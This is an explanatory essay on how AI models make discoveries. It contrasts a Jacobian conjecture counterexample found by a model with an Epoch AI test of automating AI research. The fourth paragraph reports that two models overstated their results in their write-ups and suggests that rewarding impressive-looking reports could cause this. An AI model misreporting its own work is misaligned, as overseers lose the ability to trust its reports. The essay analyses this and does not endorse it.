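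A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map with a constant, nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place. Such a map is hard to find, but anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and putting in the two points. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Maps in three dimensions with terms up to the seventh degree have 360 coefficients, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

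The model must therefore have narrowed the possibilities intelligently. Averaging out many authors' errors can't explain the discovery, since no author had the answer. But Fable was trained on both human text and reward, and it also used computation at run time, so we can't tell from the discovery which of the three was responsible.

We can assign some of the credit by general reasoning. Imitation must have supplied nearly all of the language of the problem, including what a polynomial map is and which constructions mathematicians had tried. A network starting from random weights would not learn that notation from a reward for correct answers in any practical amount of time. Reward training probably contributed the habit of checking candidates and carrying on after failures, which it strengthened in the Countdown experiments. Computation allowed the model to try more candidates, and the fast,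 exact check made them useful. To measure these contributions, researchers would have to give the pretrained version of the model the same problem, checker and amount of computation. If it also found a counterexample but needed more attempts, then reward training would have made the search faster but would not have been necessary for it to succeed.

Epoch AI tested a different kind of discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Research papers mostly report methods that worked, so a model that had learned how papers are written better than how research is done might well make this mistake.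 Rewarding models for impressive-looking reports could also produce it.

Both tasks have a goal that a program can measure, so the lack of a goal can't explain the difference. One explanation is that a candidate map takes moments to check, while a training method needs an expensive experiment whose result can be hard to interpret. Sutton offers another in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He says Go and mathematics suit current systems because their rules are known, so a program can work out what each move leads to. He thinks the field has yet to build systems that learn for themselves how a world works and then plan with that knowledge. Nobody knows the rules for how a change in training will affect a network, so in this respect Epoch's task is more like acting in the physical world than doing algebra.

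Epoch's results fit this explanation, but they come from a single task, and models have improved quickly on tasks like it. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their higher scores reflect some mixture of greater ability and that exposure.
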